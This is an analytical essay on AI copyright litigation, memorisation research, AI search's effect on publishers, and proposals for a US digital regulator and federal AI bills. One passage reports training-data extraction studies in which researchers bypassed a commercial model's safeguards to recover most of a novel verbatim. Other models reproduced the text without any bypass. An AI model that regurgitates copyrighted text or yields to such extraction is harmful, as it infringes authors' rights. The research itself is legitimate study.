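A picture that appears hundreds of times in the dataset adjusts the weights hundreds of times, so a model tends to devote more of its capacity to that picture than to others. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues had tested this on Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, published nine months before the comments. They took 350,000 of the most duplicated training images, prompted the model with their captions, and recovered about a hundred near-identical copies. This is a tiny share, but it refutes the claim that the model contains none of its training data.

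The ratio is also much lower for some language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on some 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), or roughly 60,000 GB of text. The model's 70 billion weights occupy about 140 GB in their usual format, so the ratio of training text to model size is a little over 400 to 1.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested this model in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave it short passages from books and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. For 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, the chance was at least one in two. The same was true of 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey. One of the researchers, Mark Lemley, also co-wrote *Fair Learning*, the law review article that Garcia and Rose cite to support their view that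 the technology's core does not infringe.

That method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four commercial systems by giving each the opening of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77 per cent of the same Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 about 70 per cent, though the researchers made no attempt to bypass either model's safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96 per cent after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped at 4 per cent. Few ordinary users would go to this trouble, but the results show that most of the novel could be recovered from three of the four models.

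Garcia and Rose wrote that "in an ideal model" no training content could be reproduced reliably, and they accepted that design flaws might cause infringement in particular cases. Later evidence supports this qualified claim. A model can retain almost none of its training data and still contain most of a famous novel, and the Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that weights containing memorised protected expression may be infringing copies.

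### Two rulings in June 2025

A developer can win on fair use even if a court accepts that its model stores copies of the works it was trained on, as *Bartz v. Anthropic* showed. Authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in northern California assumed, as they contended, that the model retained compressed copies, but he still held that training was fair use, calling it exceedingly transformative. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and he might have ruled differently if they had.

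Alsup treated the collection of the books as a separate matter. Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books and scan them, but it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to keep as a permanent library, and he refused to treat that as fair use. The company later agreed to settle the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The ruling supports Garcia and Rose's choice to analyse datasets separately from training, but it goes against their conclusion that datasets are generally safe, which they reached without discussing pirated sources.

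Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for the developer but disagreed with Alsup about the market. Alsup had compared the authors' fear of competition from AI to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected the analogy because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He thought this flooding of the market, which he called dilution, would often make unlicensed training unlawful. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had presented no meaningful evidence of dilution. They also could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of their books, which is consistent with the low figure for *Sandman Slim*.

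Chhabria's theory exposes a tension in the Public Knowledge comments. In their fair use analysis, Garcia and Rose say that AI models do not replace the works they train on and may enhance the market. In a later answer on authorship, they warn that generative AI lets large entertainment companies "flood an already-crowded market with low-cost alternatives". They want to address this through competition policy, labour law and a stronger safety net, because copyright has never secured a living wage for most creators. That is a reasonable view of the remedy, but the fourth fair use factor is the effect on the market, and a plaintiff could quote their warning as a description of the harm. The Copyright Office accepted dilution as a form of market harm in its 2025 report, so the issue is likely to come up in other cases.

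### Opt-outs and disclosure

Garcia and Rose want creators to have some say in whether their works are used for AI training. They argue that AI companies should honour opt-out requests, whether creators make them in advance through machine-readable flags or object later. They reject an opt-in rule because it would be impractical for so many works and would hinder fair use. They say an opt-out should cover only AI training, so that search engines and web archives can continue to index the same pages.

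Garcia and Rose do not want the law to require opt-outs, and say that ignoring one should not count as copyright infringement. Statutory damages apply to each work, so an honest mistake across a huge dataset could ruin a developer. The *Bartz* settlement came to about $3,000 a book for nearly half a million books, although that case concerned piracy. Garcia and Rose propose a separate system of enforcement instead, but do not explain how it could bind a company that had never agreed to it. They acknowledge that removing one work's influence from a trained model generally means retraining it, so a creator who objects after training can prevent only further use.

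Garcia and Rose ask for more transparency than many regulators do. They want developers to publish their full training data, partly so that outsiders can check it for bias and privacy problems. They think this would also be easier for small developers than writing summaries and reports. For sensitive data, they would instead have developers publish summaries and a regulator audit the data confidentially. But a developer that published its full dataset of copyrighted books would be giving the books away, and the argument in the comments depends on datasets not being used for that. A list of titles and sources would avoid the problem and still let authors find out whether a developer had used their work.

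### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training rejected the fair use defence in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research database whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross, a start-up, built a competing search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from the opinions themselves.

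Montgomery-Reeves (2026), the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross trained its AI. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which were graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he also held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough under the fourth fair use factor, whether or not Thomson Reuters had itself used the headnotes for that purpose.

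Public Knowledge joined five other groups in supporting Ross on appeal. Noble (2025), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, drafted their joint filing, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*. It makes a much narrower argument than the 2023 comments and does not defend AI training in general. Noble argues that nobody can own the law, that a court's holding is a fact, and that a headnote restating it has little or no originality. She also invokes merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can hardly be expressed in any other way. She adds that any protection the headnotes had was so thin that the second fair use factor, the nature of the work, should decide the case.

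Noble's main example is a headnote for *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a famous free speech ruling, in which Westlaw changed only four words of the court's sentence. Westlaw's competitor Lexis had picked out the same sentence. She acknowledged that she did not know whether this headnote was among those in dispute.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on both originality and fair use. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the editors' choices of facts and reasoning showed a minimal "creative spark". But the 2,243 headnotes differed significantly from the opinions they summarised, and Brinsa points out in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) that the court left open whether a verbatim headnote would be original. Noble's near-verbatim *Sullivan* example may therefore still be a good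 argument in another case.

The fair use ruling is harder to reconcile with the position Public Knowledge took in 2023. Ross said it used headnotes only to train its system and never showed them to customers. According to Brinsa, a consultant, the judges thought this use was "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find relevant law. The second factor favoured Ross only slightly. Ross had taken less than 0.1 per cent of Westlaw's headnotes, but this did not help its case because it had needed none of them. The fourth factor went against Ross because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

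The judges also distinguished both precedents that Garcia and Rose had relied on. Google Books served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy a book, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Accolade had to copy Sega's code to make its games work. Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free judicial opinions, but used headnotes because they were quicker. Garcia and Rose had written that preliminary copying for learning is protected even when the final product competes directly with the copyright holder's. After *Ross*, a developer in the Third Circuit cannot safely rely on that if it could have avoided the copying. Garcia and Rose's broader claim that training copies nothing remains untested there, because Ross did not dispute on appeal that its contractors had copied headnotes into the memos.

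Rightsholders and their critics disagree about how far the *Ross* decision reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, sees a threat to generative AI developers in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) summarises the owners' complaint that AI companies use their work to generate competing content and so threaten their livelihoods. *Ross* helps the owners because the court looked past the training step to the purpose of the finished product. A news publisher could make the same argument against a chatbot trained on its articles and used to answer questions about the news. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), however, says the court got the merger doctrine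 wrong and did fair use a disservice.

Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative AI and created no new expression, and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers nevertheless expect litigants to test her reasoning in the generative AI cases almost immediately. Before the appeal hearing, Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) listed three differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's system generated nothing, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with the company it copied. The first and third differences should help generative AI developers, who can point to new expression and to many uses besides replacing a particular book. The second should help novelists, because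 copyright protects novels much more strongly than summaries of court rulings.

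## Competition, AI search and the call for a digital regulator, 2023 to 2026

At the end of his May 2023 remarks to the Copyright Office, Bergmayer turned to harms that copyright law may not cover. For example, a website full of machine-written recipes may copy nobody's expression, and a translator who loses work to AI may own no copyright that anyone has infringed. He was concerned about the economics of publishing "in a world that is moving beyond search" and automated content farms polluting the web. He also expected AI to displace workers and wanted policy to consider all of them, not only those with a plausible intellectual property claim.

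He said these problems touch on copyright but are not mainly matters of copyright policy. They also added to older problems that nobody had dealt with, such as privacy and platform competition. He did not think courts and narrow statutes would be enough, and he called for an expert digital regulator to ensure "that AI tools ultimately serve the public". He admitted that he had no perfect solution. He did not describe the agency's powers, but his colleagues did later that year.

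### Would liability send readers back to websites?

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews by default, and Bergmayer commented on them to the Washington Post. According to the reporter's paraphrase, extracted in Slashdot's *Are AI-Generated Search Results Still Protected by Section 230?*, he said AI answers could ruin many publishers and creators who depend on search traffic and supply the credible information that AI relies on. The reporter added that, from that standpoint, liability that encouraged search engines to keep sending people to other websites might be, in Bergmayer's words, "a really good outcome".

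On Bergmayer's reading of Section 230, a search company can be sued over its own false summary but not over a page it links to, so each summary has an expected legal cost that a link does not. When that cost is more than the company gains by answering the question itself, the company would do better to show only links. Readers would then click through, and the sites would earn enough to keep producing facts.

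How much traffic this would restore depends on the subject of the search. Suppose a summary earns the company two cents more than a list of links. If one in a million summaries about named people leads to a $500,000 claim, each summary costs the company 50 cents on average, and it should stop showing them. If only one in ten billion recipe summaries leads to such a claim, the average cost is 0.005 cents, so the company will keep them and recipe sites would regain almost no traffic. Liability for errors also would not discourage accurate summaries, which can take just as many readers from a site.

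Even on risky subjects, Google has less drastic options than removing the summary. It can add a warning, which helped OpenAI win *Walters*, or leave out names and accusations. It can also answer by quoting a source word for word, which may preserve its Section 230 protection. It could comply with the Munich injunction by deleting the false claims. Adding links would achieve little, because AI Overviews already link to their sources. Blander answers and more disclaimers therefore seem more likely than the outcome Bergmayer hoped for, except where mistakes are common and expensive.

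### What AI summaries do to traffic

Bergmayer's underlying worry has better support. *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, reviews the research up to mid-2026 and accepts that AI Overviews appear to reduce clicks, though it opposes most of the regulators' responses.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that exposure to AI Overviews cut daily traffic to English-language Wikipedia articles by about 15 per cent, with larger losses for articles on culture than on science. Agarwal and Sen found in a field experiment that the summaries divert readers from publishers. These results are better evidence of AI's effect on traffic than the widely quoted estimate that 68 per cent of US searches now end without a click, because people also end searches without clicking for reasons unrelated to AI.

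Zhao and Berman found no clear evidence that news publishers lost traffic after ChatGPT appeared, but did find declines after AI Overviews arrived. Some of the decline was in direct visits, which do not pass through Google, so something besides the summaries may have contributed. Zhang, Cui and Zhang found that AI Overviews increased engagement on Reddit, especially in small and midsize communities. Google says the feature expands demand and that links inside the summaries get more clicks.

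"Doom" is therefore too strong for publishers in general, though a 15 per cent loss could put a site with thin margins out of business. ICLE expects the largest losses on simple factual questions and smaller ones on breaking news and original reporting. If so, the sites most at risk are those that explain known facts rather than report new ones.

### Competition law and its limits

ICLE argues that competition authorities are wrong to focus on protecting publishers. It thinks copyright law should decide whether AI companies may use publishers' work and on what terms, while competition law should protect rival AI assistants. Google puts its own summaries at the top of a dominant search engine, and a new assistant has no comparable way to reach users.

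ICLE supports this with three cases in which publishers could lose readers without having a good competition claim. A new AI company with no market power might offer the summaries, Google might offer them in a separate app, or Google might sign contracts with only the publishers it values most. Liability for false statements does not depend on market power, so Bergmayer's approach would at least apply to the first two cases, but it would not require anyone to pay for accurate summaries.

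The British government has acted more directly. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority used new powers over digital markets to require Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and model training. It later required Google to rank results by objective criteria. These are roughly the kind of rules a digital regulator could make, and they do not require anyone to prove that a summary was false. ICLE objects that such rules prejudge copyright questions that courts have not settled.

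An opt-out may also do little for a publisher if its competitors don't opt out too, because Google can answer from their articles instead. Zhao and Berman's findings suggest that sites that block AI crawlers may lose traffic because they become less visible in AI results. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* argues that judging the value of news by referral traffic ignores what news contributes elsewhere in an AI system. On that view, publishers would still be underpaid even if they regained all their lost traffic.

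### Who gains if developers must pay

Public Knowledge objects to a licensing requirement for training data partly because of its effect on competition, but the group's 2023 comments to the Copyright Office don't include the full argument. Garcia and Rose wrote that copyright liability for missed opt-outs would in effect force developers to buy licences. They called this undesirable and cited their answer to Question 13 for the reasons, but the comments skip from Question 9 to Question 15. Their other answers suggest what those reasons were. They warned that having to notify every copyright owner would restrict the supply of training data and harm competition, and that a backlash against AI could entrench the biggest publishers and distributors.

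The Justice Department made the argument explicitly in September 2026, when it supported OpenAI against the New York Times and other publishers. Walter (2026) writes in *The Justice Department Says Congress Should Decide AI Copyright. It’s Already Deciding* that the department said mandatory licensing would let a few large media companies set prices that only the biggest AI developers could afford.

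The argument is strongest when licences have a flat price. If an archive costs $50 million, a developer that spends $10 billion a year increases its spending by half of one per cent, while a start-up with $20 million cannot buy it. A fee of one per cent of revenue would not have this effect. Congress could set such a fee, and the department itself told the court that any licensing scheme should come from Congress.

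Free use of training data also benefits the largest firms. A start-up saves the licence fee but still needs computing power, which a few companies control. In July 2023, Garcia and Rose wrote to the White House science office with Lisa Macpherson and Charlotte Slaiman, warning that a cloud provider might demand a stake in an AI start-up before selling it computing power. They saw open-source models as a partial answer, because a new company could build on one instead of paying for the most expensive stage of training.

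In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson of Public Knowledge and Tumadóttir of Creative Commons (2026) describe AI companies that scrape the open web and also sign exclusive contracts for the best data. They cite a report that 30 per cent of scrapes ignore a site's robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may collect. Publishers respond with blocks, licences and lawsuits. Macpherson and Tumadóttir fear a settlement that suits large developers and rights holders and shuts out everyone else. Their account weakens the claim that fair use keeps the market open, because fair use does not prevent exclusive contracts.

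### What the regulator would do

The July 2023 filing contains the group's fullest description of an AI regulator that year. Garcia, Macpherson, Rose and Slaiman wanted existing agencies to go on policing AI in their own fields, so that housing officials, for example, would deal with biased tenant screening. Alongside them, Congress would either create a central AI regulator or greatly expand an existing agency. Drawing on a 2018 Public Knowledge paper, they gave it five jobs:

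- Support the specialist agencies and deal with problems that cut across their fields.
- Protect public values when government buys and uses AI.
- Recruit AI practitioners and build lasting expertise in government.
- Find gaps in the law.
- Coordinate American policy with other countries.

The four also wanted it to have the power to make and enforce rules. Separately, they proposed requiring dominant companies to treat competitors fairly, and suggested that the government consider funding a "public option", an AI model under democratic control.

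Public Knowledge (2023) took a broader view in a letter to the president's science advisers dated 1 August 2023, which names no authors. It favoured an expert agency for digital platforms "and perhaps now AI as well". The agency would promote competition, protect consumers and support civic discourse, and it could audit algorithms and check that products are safe. The two documents leave open whether AI and platforms should have one regulator or two, which matters for AI Overviews because they are an AI product inside a dominant platform.

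### The fight over state AI laws

With no federal regulator, dozens of states passed AI laws. In November 2025 a draft executive order against these laws leaked, and Public Knowledge called the order illegal. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the group, agreed with President Trump that the country needs one federal standard but said only Congress can enact it.

On 11 December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to study whether it could withhold rural broadband money from those states. In LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, Bergmayer said the administration was trying to bypass Congress with legal theories, and added, "I don't think they work very well". Trump's adviser David Sacks had argued that Washington could override state laws because it regulates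 interstate commerce. Bergmayer replied that states regulate interstate commerce all the time, and cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision upholding California's rules for pork, which affected farmers in other states.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) agrees that the president cannot override state laws alone. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the order does not claim to do so. The order's practical force comes from the threat of lawsuits and lost funding, which could discourage states from regulating AI even if the government's legal theories fail. TechNet, an association of technology executives, supported the order because states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, which it called a maze of conflicting requirements. The pork case Bergmayer cites rebuts a claim about what states may do when Congress has not legislated, but it would not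 stop Congress from overriding state laws.

### The 2026 bills

Congress soon considered doing so. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. It also included a study of content moderation and a duty to disclose AI-related mass layoffs. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it.

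On 23 July the two sponsors introduced only its core provisions, which cover the most advanced models, as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could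 limit how fast those companies increase their models' capabilities.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is close to Bergmayer's view that the companies should bear the cost of such harm. Otherwise, the Act overlaps with Public Knowledge's plan mostly on product safety. A search summary that draws readers away from a recipe site does not make the model behind it dangerous, and none of the powers Hashim and colleagues describe would address it. The same is true of exclusive data contracts and content farms.

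Garcia and her three co-authors warned in 2023 that extreme risks could overshadow the rest of AI policy, and the bills support that warning. They also classed human-level AI as a low-probability concern, which is harder to defend now that legislators are drafting limits on AI systems that automate AI research.

### The case against a new agency

Public Knowledge's own documents support much of the case against a new regulator. The July filing lists several agencies that were already applying old laws to AI, including the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces both competition and consumer protection law. More staff and money for these agencies might achieve a good deal without a new one. The four replied that AI is too wide-ranging for separate efforts. That argument is convincing for gaps that no agency covers, but less so for AI search, where the Commission already has authority.

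A regulator could also strengthen the companies it oversees. Garcia and Rose worried that reporting duties could have this effect, and a licensing system such as MONITOR's could cost small developers more. The July filing cites support from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as an argument for the agency, but large companies may support it because they expect to cope with its rules better than their competitors. The Google statement cited in the filing also calls for sound government policy, not for a new agency.

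Political control is a more serious problem. Public Knowledge wanted the agency to promote civic discourse, but acknowledged in the same letter that the Constitution protects most disinformation as speech. The 2025 order also gave the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission roles in the campaign against state AI laws, and Purser complained that the White House was handing invented powers to those "most anxious to do the President's bidding". A president could put the same pressure on a digital regulator, and the broad, flexible authority that Public Knowledge wants for it would give that president more ways to use the agency.
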